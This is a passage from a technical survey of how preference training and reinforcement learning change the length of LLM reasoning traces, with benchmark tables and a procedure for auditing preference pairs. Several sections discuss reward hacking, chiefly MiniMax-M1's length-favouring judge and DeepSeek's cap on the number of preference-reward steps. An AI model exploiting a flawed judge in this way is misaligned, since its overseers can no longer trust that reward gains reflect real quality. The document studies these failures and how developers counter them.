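Training on only 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics tests and up to 2.3 on the harder ones. On the harder tests, training on all 16,500 pairs gave 60% accuracy, and each selection of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that. Ranking by step coherence, which measures whether each step follows from the one before, most consistently gave the best or nearly the best results.

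This fits well with Li and colleagues' finding that shuffling the steps of training traces does much more damage than removing reasoning keywords. But the experiment lacks a comparison with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, so the result could mean that these pairs are especially informative or that any 5,000 pairs are enough. The second explanation is realistic, since Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from part of their data than from all of it, and Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important.

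The qualities are also hard to tell apart. The top 1,000 pairs for step coherence and for overall plan overlapped by 87%. Those for the use of given facts and the share of useful text overlapped by only 28%, so these two selections could in principle have led to different results. Since all five selections performed similarly at 5,000 pairs, the case for step coherence in particular is modest.

### Length in these experiments

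Length is the obvious alternative explanation for the results on long traces, and the published data can't rule it out. The appendices to *Decomposing the Delta* contain the judge's instructions, the training settings and the overlaps between selections, but no average length for chosen or rejected traces. Lee and colleagues also report no training run on pairs matched for length. Training had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which many reasoning traces exceed, and the paper doesn't specify whether longer ones were truncated or left out. Truncating the longer trace in a pair would have reduced the difference in length and possibly removed the final answer.

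The closest thing to a check is the judge's rating for useful text, which is lower for traces with digressions, circular work or excessive commentary. Stronger models scored higher on it, which suggests that their traces weren't just padded versions of the weaker models' traces, but a trace can be both denser and longer. Ettinger and colleagues likewise don't compare the lengths of the two sides when they describe how they built the Olmo 3 Think pairs, although they took steps against length bias in the Instruct data.

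*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the version of DPO used for the OLMo models divides each response's log-ratio by its length. Geng and colleagues used this version throughout, as did the Olmo 3 team, so their gains can't come from a uniform rise in the probability of every token. Lee and colleagues seem to have used the ordinary sum instead, since they list a $\beta$ of 0.2, while Geng and colleagues tried 5 or 10 with the averaged loss. If so, a uniform rise could have lowered their loss wherever other models wrote the traces and the chosen one was longer.

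Dividing by length doesn't stop a model from learning about length from the labels, as SimPO's longer chat answers suggested. The bold-section result shows how strongly a model can learn a feature that separates nearly every pair, even with an averaged loss.

#### Averages and the length of steps

Averaging can also introduce a bias. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, studied a common way of choosing traces for supervised fine-tuning, which is to keep those with the highest average log-probability under the model to be trained, on the assumption that they suit it. For each of 800 mathematics problems, they collected 20 traces from four reasoning models and applied four versions of this filter. All four favored traces with longer steps, meaning more tokens between paragraph breaks.

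The cause is the first token of each step. A new step can go in many directions, so its first word is harder to predict than the words after it. Suppose the first token has a log-probability of −6 and every later one has −0.3. A 10-token step then averages −0.87 and a 60-token step about −0.40, although the later tokens are equally predictable in both. In one of the researchers' real examples, two steps both began with "Wait", but the 13-token step averaged −1.86 and the 58-token step averaged −0.41.

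Such a filter penalises traces that often change direction in short paragraphs, whether or not the changes are useful. Total trace length had a much weaker effect. Leaving out the first token of every step when computing the average raised the trained models' accuracy by about 6 points over the best existing filter. A second correction, which used regression to estimate and subtract the effect of the number of first tokens, gained about 9 points.

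These results concern fine-tuning data and don't transfer directly to DPO. DPO compares each token's probability with its probability under the reference model, so a word that is about equally improbable under both models contributes little. SimPO is more sensitive to step length because its margin uses the average log-probability directly. Its margin starts out wider when the chosen trace has longer steps than the rejected one, so those pairs get smaller updates than pairs in which the chosen trace has shorter steps.

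## The view that the choice of pairs decides length

Some developers use preference pairs to make reasoning traces longer, and others use them to make traces shorter. If both succeed, preference training has no fixed effect on length. The model writes more when the chosen trace is usually the longer one and less when it is usually the shorter one. Length then depends on how developers choose the pairs, even if they don't consider length when choosing.

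Of two experiments from 2025, one labeled longer traces as preferred and the other labeled shorter traces as preferred. Their results are easier to compare than most because both included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that learned to reason by SFT on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

### Preferring the longer trace

In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 examples with long traces by DeepSeek-R1, and the model's accuracy levelled off after about 1,200 steps. Collecting more long traces is expensive, so they reused the old ones in preference pairs. Each chosen response was an R1 trace from the fine-tuning data, and each rejected response was a short solution to the same problem by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The two final answers matched in 8,080 pairs and differed in another 2,000. The loss was ordinary DPO, with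 $\beta$ set to 0.01.

| Benchmark | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO | Tokens after SFT | Tokens after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 82.8 | 83.4 | 5,603 | 7,568 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 21,579 | 23,901 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35.4 | 36.9 | 5,845 | 7,933 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.0 | 1,310 | 1,599 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 44.5 | 46.9 | 11,251 | 14,200 |
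| Average | 55.3 | 57.4 | 9,117 | 11,040 |

The researchers summarise these results as an 8.6% rise in accuracy and a 25.9% rise in length. Both figures are averages of the relative change on each benchmark. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points. Most of the 8.6% comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The model solved eight instead of six, a relative gain of about a third. Without AIME, the average gain is about 2.4% in relative terms, or 0.9 percentage points.

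The same pairs had mixed effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its traces grew longer on all five benchmarks and its MATH-500 score rose from 87.4% to 91.2%, but it solved 13 AIME problems instead of 17, and its average score fell by 1.3 points. The researchers attributed the AIME drop to the small number of problems. That is reasonable, but the same caution then applies to the AIME gain in the table. The results for a third model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, are more reliable because the researchers averaged its scores over three sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. Those averages rose on all five benchmarks, by 2.3 points overall.

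Length may not be the reason for these gains. DeepSeek-R1 is a far stronger reasoner than the model that wrote the rejected solutions, so the pairs also resemble the strong-over-weak pairs used in delta learning. To study the effect of the length gap, the researchers selected three sets of 1,000 pairs with average gaps of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens and trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B on each. The smallest gap gave the best average score, 58.2%, compared with 55.2% and 55.7% for the larger ones. Most of that advantage again came from AIME, but nothing in the results suggests that a larger gap helps. The sets may also have differed in difficulty, since harder problems tend to have longer traces.

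The researchers also counted reflective words, such as "wait" and "hmm", before and after pairwise training. These words became more frequent in correct MATH-500 responses, after levelling off during SFT. In one published example, the fine-tuned model had to count the two-digit common factors of 100 and 150, and answered two because it treated 10 as a single-digit number. After preference training, it switched between two and three, with many uses of "wait", before settling on three, which is correct. The counts are totals, though, and MATH-500 responses also grew by 35%, so the increase could come from longer traces that contain "wait" at about the same rate as before.

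### Early work on shortening

Research in the other direction began with overthinking, or spending many more tokens on a problem than it needs. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. It reached the answer in 39 tokens, then solved the problem 12 more times, using 901 tokens in all. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly on three sets of mathematics problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct.

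Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses per training problem from QwQ, discarded the wrong ones, and paired the shortest remaining response, as preferred, with the longest, as rejected. DPO on these pairs reduced the average MATH-500 response from 2,408 tokens to 1,930, and accuracy went from 93.0% to 94.0%. SFT on the short responses alone reduced the average only to 2,360, so DPO changed the model more than SFT did, as in the bold-section experiment.

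Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took a similar approach with its model Kimi k1.5 in early 2025. The chosen response was the shortest correct one, and the rejected responses were either longer wrong ones or correct ones at least 1.5 times as long. The rejected responses never included short wrong ones, so the pairs did not directly discourage them. Moonshot got more accuracy per token from reinforcement learning with a length penalty than from DPO.

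Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, also moved away from pairs. They sampled several solutions to each problem from the starting model and gave each solution $y$ a reward:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{ref}}(x)}{L(y)}-1+\lambda\big(A(x,y)-\bar A_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the solution's length, and $A(x,y)$ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. $\bar L_{\text{ref}}$ and $\bar A_{\text{ref}}$ are the starting model's average length and accuracy on that problem. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy counts, and the researchers used 2.

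On a problem the model always solves, a correct solution of half the usual length scores 1 and a correct solution of the usual length scores 0, so the model learns to be brief. On a problem it solves one time in ten, a correct solution of the usual length scores 1.8. But a wrong solution of half the usual length still scores 0.8, so the formula doesn't fully remove the pressure to be brief on hard problems.

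With this reward, Marco-o1-7B's solutions became 41% shorter on average over three mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.8%. DPO shortened them by 30% and lowered accuracy to 72.3%, using the two shortest correct solutions as the chosen responses and the longest as the rejected one. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose slightly under both methods, but its solutions became only 8% shorter with DPO, compared with 35% with the reward.

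Accuracy on Marco-o1 rose to 74.8% even when Luo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, which removed correctness from the reward. When they sorted 512 of the model's solutions to each of 64 problems into four length ranges, solutions in the shortest range were correct 81.1% of the time and those in the longest 75.3%. Rewarding short solutions therefore also rewarded correct ones to some extent, which likely explains the gain.

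### Length controlled preference optimization

The second of the two opposed experiments used far fewer pairs. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 1,389 competition problems. The researchers kept only the problems that the model solved all 16 times, and paired the shortest trace, as the preferred one, with the longest. Training took 50 steps and used 400 pairs.

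They call their loss length controlled preference optimization, or LCPO. Its derivation starts from SFT. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a trace. The SFT loss on a chosen trace, averaged over its tokens, is then $-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. Because $\sigma$ turns the log-odds of a probability back into that probability, the same loss has a second form:

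$$-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

This has the shape of a Bradley-Terry comparison in which the chosen trace competes against an imaginary opponent with a score of zero. To bring the loss close to zero, the model would have to predict nearly every token of the chosen trace with certainty. Real text leaves too many choices of wording for that, so SFT keeps pulling the model toward the exact text of its examples. LCPO replaces the imaginary opponent with the rejected trace:

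$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

(As published, the formula omits the first minus sign and would train the model to favour the rejected trace.) The model can now lower the loss by separating the two traces, without predicting either one perfectly. An older method, ORPO, adds this comparison to the ordinary SFT loss. Hong and colleagues argue that the SFT part dominates the loss once the model has learned the preference, so they removed that part.

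Unlike DPO, LCPO has no reference model and compares averages over tokens instead of sums. In the earlier example with a 4,000-token chosen trace and a 12,000-token rejected one, raising every token's log-probability by 0.001 lowered the DPO margin by 0.8. If the average token probabilities are 0.74 and 0.71, the same rise changes the LCPO margin by about 0.0004. A uniform rise has almost no effect on the LCPO loss, so any pressure on length must come mainly from the labels.

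Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same kind of pairs with several losses:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| SFT on the short traces | 91.0 | 3,844 | 89.4 | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0 | 2,823 | 92.8 | 1,059 |
| SimPO | 91.8 | 3,750 | 92.9 | 1,687 |
| ORPO | 91.2 | 3,137 | 91.4 | 988 |
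| LCPO | 91.4 | 2,033 | 93.0 | 796 |

LCPO shortened the traces most, but ordinary DPO also shortened MATH-500 responses by a third. The comparison puts SimPO at a disadvantage because it ran at a tenth of LCPO's learning rate for the same 50 steps, so it had less chance to change the model.

The training limit of 2,300 tokens makes the result harder to interpret. The chosen traces averaged 2,232 tokens, so many of the rejected ones must have exceeded the limit. If the software cut them off there, many chosen traces ended with an answer while the rejected ones stopped partway. The model may then have learned to finish early rather than to leave out redundant work.

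Across six mathematics benchmarks, LCPO shortened responses by an average of 54% for the larger model and 57% for the smaller one. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points for the larger model and rose by 0.1 points for the smaller. Responses also became shorter outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, the larger model used 53% fewer tokens and answered seven more of the 198 questions correctly.

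Training shortened MATH-500 responses more when the pairs came from easier problems. Pairs from problems the model always solved reduced length by 52%, and pairs from problems it sometimes solved reduced it by 42%. Even pairs from problems it never solved, where both traces were wrong, taught the model to write shorter responses, reducing length by 26% and leaving accuracy almost unchanged at 92.0%.

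### One model trained in both directions

The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B allow a partial comparison of the two directions:

| | DPO, longer trace preferred | DPO, shorter trace preferred | LCPO, shorter trace preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 tokens | 2,577 → 3,021 | 4,223 → 2,823 | 4,223 → 2,033 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 87.4 → 91.2 | 92.2 → 92.0 | 92.2 → 91.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond tokens | 4,895 → 5,604 | – | 9,237 → 4,301 |
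| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 47.0 → 49.5 | – | 49.0 → 52.5 |
| AIME 2024 tokens | 11,419 → 12,875 | – | 13,411 → 6,892 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 56.7 → 43.3 | – | 51.5 → 48.8 |

DPO lengthened this model's responses when the long traces were chosen and shortened them when the short traces were chosen. This is good evidence that the labels determine whether responses get longer or shorter when the two traces in a pair differ greatly in length. The model's MATH-500 score was almost the same after both kinds of training, and its GPQA score rose in both. A change in trace length is therefore not a reliable sign of whether preference training has improved or damaged the reasoning.

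We can't tell from the table which direction is better. The two teams measured the same untrained model at 87.4% and 92.2% on MATH-500, a gap larger than the effect of either kind of training. They sampled at different temperatures, and the team that preferred long traces left repetitive and incomplete responses out of its length averages. The pairs also differed in more than their labels. One set had about 10,000 pairs of traces generated by two other models of unequal ability. The other had 400 pairs generated by the model itself, all from problems that were easy for it. Neither team trained on the same set of traces twice, with the labels reversed the second time, which would have been the cleanest test.

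The model's behavior before training probably matters too. A model that solves a problem and then checks the answer repeatedly can cut a lot of text, while one that gives up too early may need to write more. Training toward shorter traces and training toward longer ones could therefore both help, on different models or problems.

The labels don't fully explain answer length. In Park and colleagues' chat experiments, DPO doubled the length of the model's answers even though the training pairs were nearly balanced in length. When the length gap is small, the loss itself may matter more, and the length-corrected versions of DPO address that part of the problem.

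### Where shortening costs accuracy

Wrong answers often come with longer traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found this on three mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B, and *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that reasoning models switch between approaches more often in incorrect responses. Differences in problem difficulty could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that shorter traces are better for every problem. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95% right, and uses 10,000 tokens on hard problems and gets half right. Its long traces are wrong far more often than its short ones, but stopping the hard attempts at 5,000 tokens could lower its score.

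The table below shows the relative change in tokens and the percentage-point change in accuracy on an easier and a harder test. L1 is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to keep within a token budget given in the prompt. Hong and colleagues tested L1's released models against the same baselines they used for their own models.

| Model size and method | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
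|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, SimPO (Chen and colleagues) | −45% | −0.2 | −46% | −3.4 |
| 1.5B, LCPO | −58% | +0.2 | −46% | +0.4 |
| 7B, LCPO | −52% | −0.8 | −49% | −2.7 |
| 1.5B, L1-Max | −40% | −0.8 | −78% | −6.9 |
| 7B, L1-Max | −52% | −3.4 | −73% | −26.5 |

On these tests, cutting responses by about half reduced accuracy only slightly. On AIME, the first loss in the table is one problem out of 30, and the 7B model trained with LCPO got 13 fewer attempts right out of 480. Cutting responses by three-quarters reduced accuracy much more, especially for the 7B model. L1 differs from LCPO in its training as well as in the size of the cut, so the table doesn't give an exact threshold. But it suggests that an average over easy benchmarks can hide a serious loss on hard ones. Kimi k1.5 fits this pattern. Its short-reasoning version scored 94.6% on MATH-500, against 96.2% for the long version, but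 only 60.8% on AIME 2024, against 77.5%.

Accuracy also depends on which text is removed. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues cut the chosen responses off after the first correct solution. Training on these shortened MATH-500 responses to an average of 1,016 tokens, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they kept a second correct solution as a check, responses averaged 1,331 tokens and accuracy was 92.8%. The check added about 300 tokens but seems to have prevented most of the loss in accuracy, while much of the remaining repetition seems to have been unnecessary.

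*SKIP* (2026) reports that pairs preferring a shorter correct response to a longer correct one shortened responses quickly but caused a sharp fall in performance. The researchers also used pairs that preferred a longer wrong attempt to a shorter wrong one, which encourages the model to keep working on problems it hasn't solved. *ChainPrune* (2026) adds an SFT term to DPO, much as Pang and colleagues did, to keep the reasoning from becoming too terse or incomplete.

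A label on a whole trace doesn't identify the unnecessary text. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) points out that two solutions can reach the same answer by different routes, so their lengths alone don't show which passage a model could safely omit. The amount that can be cut also varies by task. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), researchers kept only the first half of each trace and had the model answer from there. Accuracy on two programming benchmarks did not change significantly, although almost every model scored slightly lower. Scores on a bug-fixing benchmark were too low to support a conclusion.

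Selecting short traces from those a model already writes gives a smaller reduction in length. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), the shorter of two correct DeepSeek-R1 traces was on average 11.8% shorter than a randomly chosen one, and the shortest of three was 16.3% shorter. Accuracy could not fall in this comparison because every trace was correct. Training that halves a model's average trace length has to change its behaviour much more, including on problems it might get wrong.

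Two measurement choices can make shortening look better or worse than it is. If researchers average length only over correct answers, as in *ChainPrune*, a more accurate model can appear wordier because it solves more of the hard problems. If they count only the trace, they may miss reasoning that has moved into the answer section. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that when it cut traces off very early, some models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, continued reasoning there.

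### Auditing a set of pairs

Training on preference pairs can change the length of a model's output even when the pairs were built without regard to length. Right-over-wrong pairs will often favour the shorter trace, and strong-over-weak pairs can favour either. This is easy to check before training.

The first step is to compare lengths within each pair using $\log(|y_w|/|y_l|)$, which is positive when the chosen response is longer. Lengths should be counted with the tokenizer of the model to be trained, after the same truncation as in training, and separately for traces and answers. The next step is to find the median and the share of positive values for each data source and difficulty level, as well as overall, because an overall share of 50% could combine one source in which the longer trace is chosen 80% of the time with another in which it is chosen 20% of the time.

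The next step is to count markers such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", hedging phrases, headings and paragraph breaks, both in total for each trace and per 1,000 tokens. If chosen traces contain more uses of "wait" than rejected ones but at the same rate, the difference comes from length. If the rate differs as well, the chosen traces also differ in style.

Then test whether a simple classifier can pick the chosen trace without reading the reasoning. Put the two traces of each pair in random order, call them $A$ and $B$, and fit a logistic regression:

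$$P(A \text{ is chosen}) = \sigma\big(w^\top(f(A)-f(B))\big)$$

Here $f$ is a list of surface features, such as the logarithm of the length and the marker rates, and $w$ is the list of weights the regression learns. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score that depends only on these features. The test set should contain a fifth of the problems, with all pairs from one problem on the same side of the split.

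If accuracy on the held-out problems is near 50%, these features barely help predict the label. At 90%, a model could rank most pairs correctly without learning anything about reasoning. Hong and colleagues used length as the rule for choosing traces, so length alone would identify the chosen trace in every one of their pairs. The classifier's loss is a finer measure than accuracy. With evenly split labels, guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so a held-out loss of 0.35 means surface features supply about half of the information in the labels.

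A high classifier score doesn't prove that the model will learn only surface features, since sounder reasoning may also be shorter or contain more checks. Training three copies of the model can test this. The first copy trains on pairs whose two traces have lengths and marker rates so similar that the classifier does little better than chance. The second trains on an equal number of pairs drawn at random from the full set. If both improve by the same amount, the surface differences probably didn't cause the improvement. The third trains on the random pairs with their labels reversed, which shows how far the labels control length.

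If the audit finds an unwanted difference, the developer can adjust the lengths without making length the criterion, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3 Instruct.

A low classifier score is not a guarantee either, because the feature list may leave out the habit that matters. Developers should therefore also measure length, marker rates and accuracy on a fixed set of new problems during training, and report results on the hard ones separately.

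## What happens when a learned judge scores traces throughout training

A developer can audit a set of preference pairs before training because the traces already exist. This isn't possible in reinforcement learning with a learned judge (a reward model or an LLM judge), because the model writes new traces at every step and the judge's scores change the model that writes the next ones.

DPO doesn't score the text the model writes during training, so a habit can grow far beyond anything in the data, as in the bold-section experiment. A live judge could give an answer with 81 bold sections a low score. But with a live judge, the model can also learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, including features too rare to matter in a fixed dataset.

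Suppose a judge overrates a phrase that appears in 1 trace in 10,000. A set of 20,000 pairs would contain the phrase about four times, which is unlikely to affect the model much. In reinforcement learning with 512 new traces per step, the phrase initially appears about once every 20 steps. If the rewards raise its odds by an average of 5% per step, it appears in just over 1% of traces after 100 steps and in half of them after about 190. A developer who checked at step 100 could easily miss it.

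### Length-seeking in MiniMax-M1

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, ran into this problem with length. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how the company trained an open reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning began with problems that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, logic and programming. The team then gradually mixed in 25,000 general tasks that needed a learned judge.

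The judge was a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its verdict. On tasks without a known answer, such as creative writing, it compared each response with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1 for worse, similar or better. The team had tested the judge against blind human judgments and checked whether its verdicts stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. The judge still preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning, even when shorter ones may have been better.

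MiniMax first tried to fix the judge before training the model. The team varied the length, source and quality of the judge's training data, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changed its architecture. These measures often failed to prevent the bias once reinforcement learning began, probably because tests on existing responses can't cover the text a model writes after hundreds of updates. Park and colleagues found a similar gap between training data and new outputs in DPO.

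The team then monitored output length during training. When outputs grew longer without improving task success or depth of reasoning, it recalibrated the judge immediately. It also clipped and normalized the rewards so that extreme scores had less influence.

The judge's three-point scale should already have limited the damage. Once every response to a prompt beats the reference answer, they all score 1, and writing more can't raise the score. The incentive to write more remains on prompts where the model sometimes ties or loses, and that was evidently enough to cause problems.

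MiniMax's account is useful because it comes from a full-scale training run, but it gives no figures for the judge's bias or the growth in length it caused. It also omits the threshold for recalibration, how often the team had to recalibrate, and what changed in the judge each time. The published length curves cover mathematics and programming, where average responses passed 20,000 tokens while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68% to 80%. A program checks those answers, so the growth is weak evidence about the judge, though habits learned on the general tasks may have spread to mathematics and programming.

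### DeepSeek's limit on preference rewards

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek found that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, so it used only programmed rules, rather than a learned judge, to reward reasoning tasks in mathematics, programming and logic.

General requests still needed a judge, so the team trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. The model scored only the final reply. To create the pairs, the team had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, judge each one four times with the responses in random order. The team kept pairs with a clear winner and ensured that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset.

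Even after these precautions, DeepSeek limited how long the model trained on the preference reward. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, having found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The table compares the model before and after the whole final stage:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
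| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a language model) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat, scored by a language model) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.2 | 71.5 |

Scores rose most on the two tests in which a language model compares replies. Some of that gain may come from learning to write replies that this kind of judge rates highly, especially on ArenaHard, because DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. The reasoning scores didn't fall over the 400 training steps.

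The right limit depends on the reward model, the learning rate and the data. In the rare-phrase example, the phrase would take over in fewer than 400 steps. Stopping early gives a model less time to exploit a judge, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

### Longer traces without a judge

Traces also grow in training that uses no judge, so growing traces are not good evidence of a biased judge. Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for formatting the trace and answer correctly. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became steadily longer. Its use of "wait" also increased suddenly at one point.

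Some of the extra length was probably useful work. After 8,200 steps, the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Padding alone is unlikely to have raised accuracy. Some of the jump may have come from attempts that the old limit had cut off before they reached an answer, but those attempts also needed the extra tokens.

The reflective phrases also predated R1-Zero's training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Its responses contained "wait", "aha" and statements about checking the problem again. R1-Zero produced such reflection more often, but responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

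Details of the training algorithm can also affect these words. MiniMax noticed that its base model gave low probabilities to "however", "recheck", "wait" and "aha". Common algorithms ignore a token once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio, and rare tokens reach that limit quickly. The reflective words therefore stopped influencing training after the first of several updates on each batch. MiniMax changed the algorithm so that they continued to influence later updates.

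### How GRPO averages over tokens

Another possible cause of longer traces lies in the loss that many developers use for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses to each problem and compares their rewards. If response $y_i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

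where std is the standard deviation. Correct responses have positive advantages and wrong ones have negative advantages, unless the whole group gets the same reward. In the usual version of GRPO, leaving aside its limits on large updates, training then moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

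Dividing by $|y_i|$ averages the update over the tokens of the response, so the effect of a reward depends on the response's length.

Suppose a model gives two wrong responses to the same problem, one with 2,000 tokens and the other with 8,000. If half of the responses in the group are correct, both wrong ones have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −1/2,000 in the short response and −1/8,000 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the short response four times as strongly per token, and over many problems the model's wrong responses tend to become longer.

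If both responses are correct, the same arithmetic favours the short one:

| | Weight per token, 2,000 tokens | Weight per token, 8,000 tokens | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | +0.0005 | +0.000125 | Correct responses become shorter |
| Both wrong | −0.0005 | −0.000125 | Wrong responses become longer |

Dividing by length corrected a bias in DPO, where the score is a sum over tokens, but it causes one in GRPO, where the score comes from the answer checker and extra tokens can't raise it. Without the division, GRPO would count two wrong responses to the same problem as equally bad, whatever their lengths.

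#### Testing a corrected version

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with both methods. Responses grew along with the reward under both, so the division by length can't explain all of the growth. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses on five mathematics benchmarks much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, the experiment doesn't show exactly how much the division by length contributed.

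Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, contain the same division, though PPO's standard formula doesn't. Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero may therefore have had this bias. It is less clear whether R1-Zero itself had it, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and doesn't divide by length.

Two other experiments support this. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. The test had only 100 problems, and the wrong answers could also have become longer because the model had learned to solve the easier problems, leaving only the hard ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) used a simpler training method with similar averaging and found that training on both correct and wrong responses gave longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

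Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, provide a less direct test. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only its correct responses or only its wrong ones, with ordinary GRPO and then with the corrected version. They tested each model with its usual limit of 32,768 tokens and again with a limit of 8,192:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | With the 8,192-token limit | Points lost |
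|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong responses only | 34.95 | 29.69 | 5.26 |
| GRPO, correct responses only | 34.01 | 30.26 | 3.75 |
| Corrected, wrong responses only | 33.18 | 28.28 | 4.90 |
| Corrected, correct responses only | 33.65 | 29.95 | 3.70 |

A larger drop in accuracy suggests that a model relies more on traces longer than 8,192 tokens. With GRPO, the model trained on wrong responses dropped 1.5 points more than the one trained on correct responses. With the corrected version, the gap was still 1.2 points. If the division by length were the main reason learning from failures produces long traces, the gap should have shrunk much more. But Mu and colleagues report accuracy here, not trace length, and differences this small may be noise.

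MiniMax's experience also suggests that averaging within each response isn't the only cause. Its loss gave every token in a group the same weight, yet wrong responses still grew much faster than correct ones. Many reached the length limit, and their later parts turned into garbled text. The team blamed the combination of equal token weights and GRPO's advantages, which let large penalties build up near the end of long wrong responses. It began stopping a response once the model had predicted 3,000 tokens in a row with more than 99% probability each, a sign of repetition, and it brought back some averaging within each response.

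#### The role of difficult problems

Harder problems can lengthen traces because they need more steps. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that harder problems should strengthen the averaging effect, since the model produces more wrong responses. That argument is incomplete because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the wrong responses together never outweigh the correct ones, however many there are. A problem that the model always gets wrong has no effect, because every response has the same reward. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem from two widely used datasets, only 47% of the problems in one and 27% in the other produced a mixture of right and wrong answers.

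But some of the length that reinforcement learning produces is unnecessary. The same researchers further trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, with an added reward for correct responses that were shorter than average on problems it usually solved. Its average response length fell from 6,057 to 4,492 tokens over four mathematics tests, with little change in accuracy.

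### Traces that the answer doesn't depend on

A reward for correct answers can also make traces worse without making them longer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained with this reward use their traces, and whether the traces contain enough to support the answer.

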